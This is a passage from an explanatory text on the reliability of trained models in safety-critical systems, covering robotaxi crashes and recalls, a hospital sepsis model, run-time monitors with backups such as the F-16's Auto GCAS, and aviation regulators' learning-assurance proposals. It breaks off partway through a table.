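The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian kept changing its label for her, and labelling objects is a job for a trained model. But the rules that discarded her tracking history and delayed the braking were design decisions that an engineer could have found by reading the design. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber's test cars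 had already been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, but most were minor rear-end collisions that would not have exposed these rules.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and removed the one-second delay. It then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version and told the NTSB that the car would have started braking about four seconds before impact. This is good evidence about that crossing but little evidence about other pedestrians. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 without ever running a driverless service.

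### Cruise in San Francisco: moving after a crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Engineers from Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. One of its cameras captured the woman's legs, but the system did not track them. The handwritten rule for side impacts was to move out of traffic. That is sensible after a minor scrape, so the rule would have been reasonable if the classification had been correct.

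According to a chronology filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise told the agency that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless fleet had covered about 5 million miles by then. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was only 5% to 39%.

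NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* traces the fault to the collision detection subsystem. Cruise updated the software so that the car would stay where it was, starting with its supervised test cars. By the 3/n rule, Cruise would have needed to drive about 30 million miles without a recurrence to show that the fault now occurred less than once in 10 million miles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the repaired software never had a driverless service record.

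### Waymo: poles, gates and chains

Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi fleet, has recalled its software repeatedly. In such a recall, the company reports a defect to NHTSA and usually updates the cars remotely, often before it files the report.

In May 2024 a Waymo car drove into a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley at 8 mph. The software had detected the pole but given it a low damage score, a number meant to reflect the harm from hitting it. Waymo corrected the score, updated its map and recalled 672 vehicles.

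Waymo took longer to fix its vehicles' collisions with gates and chains across the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions, and Waymo later reported nine more. None caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the objects or responded to them, which leaves open whether the trained part was at fault. Waymo says it found the problem before NHTSA did, and that a version released in November 2024 "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions. The report gives no collision rate from before or after that release, so outsiders cannot check the size of the reduction.

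### School buses: a fault that arrived with an update

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In September 2025, Waymo cars began to drive on too early after stopping for these buses.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car would then move off. The feature had been harmless with the old predictions, so the more than 100 million driverless miles Waymo had driven on earlier releases could not have revealed the problem.

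Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, the same month media reports led NHTSA to open an investigation. Every car received the repair between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo says it validated the change before releasing it, but does not describe how in the filing.

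Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the repair. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened since then. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

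At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped correctly on 12 January and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Repairing the software could not have prevented the assistant's mistake, but a car designed not to pass a bus it had correctly recognised would have stayed stopped despite the wrong answer.

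### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones is the clearest case of a problem that recurred after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such events. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

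According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, or both. The first suggests a problem in perception, and the second a problem in planning. Waymo changed both perception and planning, made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more cases between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California barred the driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News) reports that the state complained that the incidents had recurred after corrective action. Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere and recalled all 4,488 vehicles before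 it had a permanent remedy. Nobody was hurt in these incidents.

Perception seems to have worked better in the flooding cases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a car could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, slow down, and still not stop. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a full repair, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

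Waymo's second recall in November 2026 concerned hand signals. A car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. As in Tempe, the system may have lost information it already had, whereas a human driver would remember that the officer was there. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had finished updating the fleet by 6 November.

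### Crash rates against human drivers

The fleet that had these failures has a very good overall crash record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is 82% fewer injury crashes, a difference of 841. There were 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a difference of 55.

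These figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected at the human rate. If the crashes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 79% to 85%, allowing only for chance variation in Waymo's count. Waymo's cars were in only about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected, so the interval is wider, at 85% to 99%. An earlier paper by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and reported an 85% reduction in serious crashes, with an interval of 39% to 99%.

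None of these intervals allows for error in the human crash rate, which depends on several choices. Drivers don't report every minor injury to the police, whereas Waymo must report any contact to the federal government. Waymo therefore applies a 32% correction to the human injury crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The 32% is the estimated share of injury crashes that go unreported, so the correction raises the human rate by about 47% (1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.47). Without it, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison cannot match the time of day, that it almost never snows in the cities concerned, and that freeways are left out. The headline figures therefore contain no evidence about the closed-lane failures.

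Empty cars also bias any comparison based on injuries in Waymo's favor. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), and a crash can injure fewer people when the car is empty.

Counting all the crashes that a person would normally report to the police avoids most of that bias. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did this for about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that the cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. The estimate is based on 64 crashes, so its margin of error from chance alone runs from 59% to 75%. The researchers also had to judge from written descriptions which crashes were serious enough to report. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis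 show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate in a small Austin sample.

Other critics object that the human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their view that the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. It matters less to pedestrians, who share the road with all of these drivers.

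Deaths are still too rare to compare. Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed for a comparison, but its cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025, both when other people ran into them. The software also changed many times over those miles. On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars very likely injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do, but it is unproven that they kill fewer.

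### Tesla's supervised systems

Tesla's driver assistance has covered far more miles than Waymo's system, but its record is much harder to interpret because a person is supposed to watch the road and take over. A crash usually means that both the system and the driver failed, and either may have contributed to a mile without a crash.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Crashes continued, and four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In October 2024 it began investigating the more capable Full Self-Driving system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. Tesla has since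 launched a robotaxi, the Cybercab, in Austin. NHTSA began investigating it a day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### A sepsis model in another hospital

A trained model can also do badly on ordinary cases when people use it in a new place. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before any outside group had published a large test of it.

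Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect model. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, but Wong's team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

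Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team dated the start of sepsis differently, which changed what counted as a right answer. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) later found another reason. The model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected an infection, a shortcut like the painted stripes of a pedestrian crossing.

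Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. This should reduce the mismatch between hospitals, but each hospital then has a different model to check. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis. It was the first AI-based sepsis tool to go through the agency's review.

The failure in Michigan was common enough that an ordinary test on a few thousand local patients would have exposed it, but nobody had published such a test.

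### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that finding surprises on the road and fixing them may not make a self-driving car safe enough, depending on how many kinds of surprise there are.

Suppose surprises of kind i happen λᵢ times per mile, and engineers permanently fix each kind as soon as they have seen it once. After n miles, the expected rate of the surprises that remain is

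Σ λᵢ · e^(−λᵢn).

In two hypothetical worlds, a new car meets 10 surprises per million miles, and engineers perfectly fix each kind of surprise after it first occurs. In the first world there are 10 kinds, each occurring about once per million miles, and after 5 million miles the fixes have removed over 99% of the risk. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring about once per 10 billion miles. After 5 million miles, the engineers have fixed about 50 kinds and removed 0.05% of the risk. After 271 million miles and some 2,700 fixes, they have removed less than 3%. The rare kinds are called the "tail", and the tail is heavy if they make up much of the total risk.

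Waymo's recalls allow a rough test. They include one from February 2024, after two cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes because a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. Counting each kind of failure once, in the year of its first recall, gives:

| Period | Driverless miles, approximate | New kinds of failure recalled | Miles per new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 million | 2 (towed truck, pole) | 20 million |
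| 2025 | 120 million | 2 (gates and chains, school buses) | 60 million |
| 2026, to November | 180 million | 3 (floods, closed freeway lanes, hand signals) | 60 million |

The rate of new kinds of failure per mile fell and then stopped falling. A heavy tail would produce this pattern, but with counts this small it could easily be chance. Some of the new kinds appeared because Waymo expanded to freeways and to cities with heavier storms. Recalls also depend on what a company and its regulator consider serious. Still, the table makes it hard to believe that there were only a few kinds of failure to find and that nearly all of them have been found.

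Koopman's argument rests on the generous assumption that every fix works, but two of the seven kinds of failure came back. "Closed freeway lane" covers many situations, some with ramp signs and others with cones, and the layout differs at every site. The situations within a single recall can therefore have a heavy tail of their own. KataGo's developers had the same difficulty with rings of stones, where training against one kind did not protect the program from others.

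Operators and engineers can also guard against many surprises at once instead of fixing them one at a time. An operator can withdraw from a whole class of conditions, as Waymo did with freeways, without listing what might go wrong there. Engineers can add a general rule, such as braking for any solid object in the car's path however the model labels it, to cover many kinds of surprise that nobody has seen.

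The heavy tail is also compatible with Waymo's low injury rate. The gate, school-bus and closed-lane failures injured nobody, so they did not raise that rate. They matter because the next car to enter a closed lane might hit a road worker. Infobae reports a related criticism from Koopman, who says safety dashboards can make edge cases seem less important than they are.

### One driver in 4,488 cars

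Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one goes wrong at a confusing set of cones, the next will probably do the same, whereas only some human drivers would go wrong and most wouldn't. Seven Waymo cars went wrong in this way on 18 May 2026. Those seven events are statistically closer to one failure than to seven, and confidence intervals that treat every event as independent are too narrow. Shared software can also take many cars out of action at once, as happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco.

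Because the cars share the same software, a fix prompted by one car's mistake can improve every car. The school-bus update reached the whole fleet in 12 days, and no retraining programme could reach all human drivers that quickly.

Each update makes part of the earlier record obsolete. How much depends on what changed, which is hard to determine for a retrained network. The cautious approach is to count only the miles driven since the last major release. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At its average rate, its cars would be involved in about 34 injury crashes during a release that lasted three months, so a doubling to 67 would be clear. They would be involved in about one serious crash every six months. If an update tripled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number for the quarter would still be under two, too few to distinguish the change from bad luck before the next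 release.

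## Trials of trained models behind a monitor or a backup

Engineers who can't find out how often a trained model fails can still limit the harm from its failures by adding a run-time monitor. This separate component checks the system during operation and switches control to a backup when the system is about to break a safety condition. If the monitor and backup can recover from anything the model does, engineers can verify those two parts and leave the model unverified.

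### A car, a wall and a switch

This arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a car driving towards a wall. The car must never hit the wall, but a monitor that checked only for contact would be useless, because a car two feet away at 100 mph hasn't hit the wall yet and can't stop in time.

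The monitor therefore checks whether the backup, which only brakes, could still stop the car before the wall. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration. At 20 m/s, with brakes that achieve 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. If the system takes half a second to react and the car holds its speed meanwhile, the backup must take over at least 50 metres from the wall.

Several times a second, the system goes through three steps:

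1. The model proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The monitor calculates the car's position and speed after that command.
3. If the backup could still stop the car from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup brakes.

The proof works like a loop invariant. At the start, braking would keep the car safe, and the monitor passes only commands that keep this true, so braking will always keep the car safe. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the verification when they change the model.

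The argument depends on how hard the car can brake. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², then after a takeover at 50 metres it still hits the wall at about 14 metres per second.

A simple formula can seldom describe every position from which an aircraft can recover, so the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current position on each cycle. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses run-time checks to avoid verifying even the backup in advance. In such designs, the monitor checks every plan the backup proposes, and if one fails, the system follows the last plan that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, this kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

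The backup can be much less capable than the model, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises. A car's backup only has to stop the car safely, not drive it to its destination. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 uses a related idea without machine learning. It has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws, which keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

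### ASTM F3269

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets design requirements for this architecture. The standards organisation ASTM International first published F3269 in 2017 for drones, and according to the 2021 revision, parts of it may also suit crewed aircraft.

F3269 calls for a monitor, a switch, at least one recovery function and an "input manager". The input manager rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and checks whether the remaining data are consistent with each other and with how an aircraft can move. Only checked data may reach the monitor and the recovery functions.

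Designers must also work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and the recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. They may use the system only in those conditions. If a drone's parachute needs 100 feet to open, it gives no coverage below that height, however good the monitor is.

The designers must account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They must also prevent harmful jolts during a transfer of control. The JetBlue A320, for example, probably pitched down in 2025 as control passed from one computer to another.

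F3269 requires each part to meet the assurance level that the safety assessment calls for, but it sets no failure rate. Ancel et al. (2022), writing about NASA's work on drones, describe the usual principle: the monitor should be simpler than the system it checks, independent of it, and at a higher assurance level. But even level A does not specify how often a monitor will miss a failure.

### One chance in 100,000

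The probability that the whole system fails is

P(model fails) × P(monitor or backup fails, given that the model has failed).

If the model fails once in 10,000 hours and the target is one system failure in a billion hours, at most one in 100,000 of the model's failures can get past the monitor or backup.

Adding a monitor and a backup reduces the testing needed only if engineers can prove that both work, or can cause realistic model failures on purpose. Suppose the model fails once in 10,000 hours and the complete system may fail only once in a billion hours. The monitor and backup may then mishandle at most one model failure in 100,000. To show this by the 3/n rule, they would have to handle 300,000 model failures without a mistake. Collecting that many natural failures takes 3 billion hours, as long as testing the complete system.

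The second probability is also easy to underestimate. Suppose a monitor misses half of the dangers in very heavy rain, which makes up one in 50,000 flight hours, and none in other weather. If dangers are equally common in all weather, it misses one in 100,000 overall. But if 1% of the model's failures happen in very heavy rain, the monitor misses one in 200 of those failures, and the system fails 500 times as often as the target allows.

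This is a common-cause failure. The 787's four generator control units and Ariane 5's two navigation units are the purest examples, because the units in each set ran identical software. Writing each unit's software separately removes only some of the shared causes.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the best-known experiment on this question, published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Students at two American universities wrote the versions from the same specification, without working together.

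The versions were fairly reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs. If the failures had been independent, at least two versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. The published counts also show what a vote among three versions would have achieved, if we treat the vote as wrong whenever two of them fail:

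| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | about 700 |
| Three versions voting, on average | 37 |
| Three versions voting, if failures were independent | about 1 |

Voting reduced failures about 19-fold, which is a substantial gain. An engineer who assumed independence would have expected a reduction of more than 600-fold.

Some programmers made the same mistake. Others made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs, so keeping the teams apart could not have prevented all the shared failures. The programs were small student exercises with far higher failure rates than flight software, so the ratio of 37 to 1 does not apply to aircraft. A monitor also has a different task from the model it checks, which should reduce the overlap in failures, but there is no general way to calculate how much remains.

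Separately trained networks also share errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers with different designs failed on the same pictures much more often than chance would predict. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared a large number of language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

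*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), by Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, reports that networks trained by very different methods share fewer errors than networks that differ only slightly. Using a second network as a monitor could therefore reduce failures, but none of these studies supports a shared-failure probability near one in 100,000. A stronger approach is to give the monitor different sensors and a simpler task.

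### The F-16 that flies itself away from the ground

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is built this way, and ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as an example in F3269. In Auto GCAS, the unverified component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

Auto GCAS combines measurements of the aircraft's motion with a stored map of the terrain. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5g. If that path, with a safety buffer, would meet the ground, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre, then hands control back once the aircraft is clear.

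In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers had to avoid takeovers that would annoy an alert pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded that the system would not interfere with normal flying if it took over only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. The first requirement was to do no harm, the second was not to interfere, and the third was to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots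 can switch the system off or choose smaller buffers for low flying.

Air Combat Command reports that testing up to autumn 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Even if all the recoveries were independent, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure per recovery would be about one in 560. This is an excellent result for a fighter, but the limit is about 180 times the one-in-100,000 figure in the airliner example.

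The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Counts of saves can't confirm that figure, because they leave out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

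A monitor and backup with a miss rate of 2% still prevent 98% of failures. But if they guarded an airliner's trained model that failed once in 10,000 hours, the combination would fail once in 500,000 hours, 2,000 times as often as the target allows.

When an aircraft has several backups, one recovery can conflict with another. For example, a dive that avoids another aircraft may lead into a mountain. The laboratory has combined Auto GCAS with a system for avoiding other aircraft, so that the two can choose a manoeuvre together. Hobbs and colleagues note that combining systems in this way gives better solutions but costs much more than keeping them separate and ranking the dangers.

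### Trained agents in the cockpit

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Trained agents first flew it in December 2022 in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In April 2024 DARPA announced that 21 test flights had included dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, and DARPA said they had not needed to during the dogfights.

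DARPA did not publish who won, or how often the agents made errors that the pilots or the aircraft's safety limits might have had to correct. Twenty-one flights without a serious failure would be compatible with a failure rate of one flight in seven. The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the trials, so the flights did not test one fixed system. The flights do show that trained agents can fly demanding manoeuvres in a real fighter while a person supervises.

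The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing announced a similar trial in June 2025. Helsing's Centaur agent flew a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June, practising long-range combat. On the third flight, its opponent was a real aircraft. A pilot on board could take over. The companies reported success but gave no failure rate, and three flights are far too few to estimate one.

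Civil work has started with slower tasks. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a neural network that guides an aircraft along runways and taxiways using a camera. Separate monitors use GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing, and the system relies on the monitor with the highest confidence estimate. A "contingency manager" can slow or stop the aircraft. The designers planned to generate the manager and the monitor selector from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. They also aimed to minimise unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft may obstruct one that is landing.

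A later demonstration applied the idea to two aircraft on converging paths. A neural network and a conventional planner each proposed an escape route, and a checker predicted where each route would lead, then selected one. Some scenarios used a deliberately defective network. Engineers can plant faults to test a monitor on many model failures without waiting for natural ones. However, a monitor that catches planted faults may still miss natural ones.

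### Monitors that ask the model how sure it is

When no independent sensor is available, engineers can use a model's own uncertainty estimates to check its output, as Valentin and colleagues did for a landing system in 2025. Their system calculates the aircraft's position from the runway corners that the network marks, then works out where the corners should appear from that position. It divides each mismatch by the network's uncertainty estimate, squares the results and adds them up. A large total means that no possible position fits all the corners.

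The team tested the check by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position in the network's predictions for the validation images. The totals for these altered cases were clearly separate from the normal ones, which is good evidence that the check catches that error. But the error was artificial, and the team says that further studies must confirm the model's success on real-world images. The check still accepts errors that are consistent across all the corners, as with a parallel runway.

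It also needs accurate uncertainties. The network was slightly overconfident, and the team suggests increasing its stated uncertainties by about 20%. With four corners and normally distributed errors, the total in ordinary conditions exceeds a threshold T with probability e^(−T÷2). A threshold of 27.6 therefore gives one false alarm per million images. If the true errors are 20% larger than stated, the probability becomes

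e^(−27.6 ÷ (2 × 1.2²)) ≈ 68 in a million.

At 30 images a second, treating the images as independent, that is a false alarm about every eight minutes instead of every nine hours.

Other monitors try to recognise inputs unlike the training data, because a network's performance guarantees do not hold for them. Experiments show that this can be hard. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues used pictures of animals and vehicles to train models to estimate how probable an image was. The models assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the training pictures. In the same year, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that networks' uncertainty estimates became less reliable as test images grew more distorted. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave some of the best results but did not remove the problem.

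Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some hidden failures. The three-unit network gives wrong answers for inputs midway between two training points, and nothing about those inputs looks unusual.

### When a monitor cannot help

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), an FAA-sponsored report, assessed run-time assurance and contingency management among other ways to reduce risk. It concludes that aviation needs better methods for handling uncertainty in trained models, new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems. AVSI, an aerospace industry research group, has listed as an open question which conditions prevent a Simplex architecture from working.

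A monitor needs a safety condition that it can check. It can use a map and the aircraft's position to check whether a path will hit the terrain, but it can't check whether a camera has missed a pedestrian unless it can find pedestrians better than the model can. Engineers can sometimes substitute a simpler condition, such as whether radar detects any solid object ahead. That check would not help a landing system that had identified the wrong runway if both runways were clear.

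The system also needs a safe state that the backup can bring it to. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, and the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to make a crash scene safer. An aeroplane can circle but must eventually land, so a backup for a landing system has to be able to land or to climb away and hand over to something that can land. Conventional automation can now land some light aircraft. In December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after a loss of cabin pressure. Its operator said that the pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system in control.

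A monitor that gets its information from the model's perception will share the model's mistakes. For example, a monitor that only checks the planned path against detected objects will approve a path through an object the network missed. Extra cameras would not solve this for a landing system at night, because darkness would affect all of them. A monitor based on GPS would be more independent.

The last limit is the rate of false takeovers. A monitor that checks once a second and wrongly intervenes on one check in 10,000 will take over by mistake about every 2.8 hours. If the model fails once in 10,000 hours, that is about 3,600 false takeovers for each real failure. During Auto GCAS's development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

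A false takeover can also be dangerous. In both 737 MAX crashes, MCAS intervened when the aircraft did not need its help. If one false takeover in 10,000 caused a catastrophe, the monitor could make at most one false takeover per 100,000 hours and still meet the target of one catastrophe per billion hours.

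## What regulators propose to ask of trained models

A company needs an aviation authority's approval to put a trained model on a civil aircraft, even if the model has a monitor and a backup. Following DO-178C can't produce all the evidence needed for approval, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements. EASA has therefore developed learning assurance, a planned series of checks on a model's data, training and behaviour. Companies already use it in real projects, but as of the end of 2026 neither EASA nor the FAA has made it a general rule.

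### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm goes back up through tests of the code, the component and the whole aircraft. The V has no step for learning, so in 2020 EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean proposed a W, which is two Vs side by side. The first V goes down from the model's requirements through the data to training, then up to verifying the trained model on the developers' computers. The second goes down to producing the version that will run on the aircraft, then up to verifying it.

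The W separates errors in what a model learned from errors introduced when engineers converted the trained model to run on smaller hardware.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets objectives for each step. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with people and may act automatically under their oversight. These levels describe the human's role and are separate from design assurance levels A to E.

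### Defining the conditions and the data

For a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft, developers start by defining the operational design domain of the whole system, which might be daytime flight in clear weather below 10,000 feet. The model needs a more detailed description because its output depends on anything that changes the picture, such as the angle of the sun, haze, the background, and how many pixels the other aircraft fills. EASA asks developers to list these parameters and link them to the conditions for the whole system.

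EASA calls a situation an edge case if one parameter has a rare value and a corner case if several do at once. Corner cases are hard to cover because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, give 1,125 possible pairs of ranges and about 9.8 million full combinations. A team could collect images for every pair but could hardly do so for every full combination. Its list of parameters would include only those that somebody thought of. Airbus's engineers had not thought of two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and a learning-assurance team could also overlook a condition.

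Before collecting any data, the developers specify where it must come from, how accurate its labels must be, and how completely and in what proportions it must cover the domain. Complete coverage and realistic proportions conflict. If low sun and haze occur together in one image in 10,000, a realistic set of 100,000 images contains only about ten examples, too few for training or testing. A team can add more, but must then correct for their overrepresentation when it estimates the failure rate in service. A sensible solution is to keep two test sets, one in realistic proportions and one full of rare cases.

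The data checks then establish whether the collected data meets those requirements. Labels matter most because they replace the missing specification. If 100 of 10,000 test images had wrong labels, a perfect model would appear to make 100 mistakes, and a model that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes would score better. The test could not show whether a model's true error rate was 1% or 0.1%.

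Developers also split the data into three sets. They fit the model to the first, use the second to choose between designs, and keep the third for the final test. All the data from one flight or place has to go into the same set. If a team shuffles individual video frames, nearly identical frames a thirtieth of a second apart end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model can pass the test by memorizing training frames.

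### Checking the trained model

For training, EASA asks applicants to record their choice of model, the measure of error that training reduces and the starting conditions, and to show that they can reproduce the result. This addresses part of the problem that D'Amour and colleagues found, because a team can recreate the copy it tested, but doing so doesn't show that the team chose the right copy.

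The objectives closest to hidden failures come next, when the developers verify the trained model:

| Property | What EASA asks applicants to show | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
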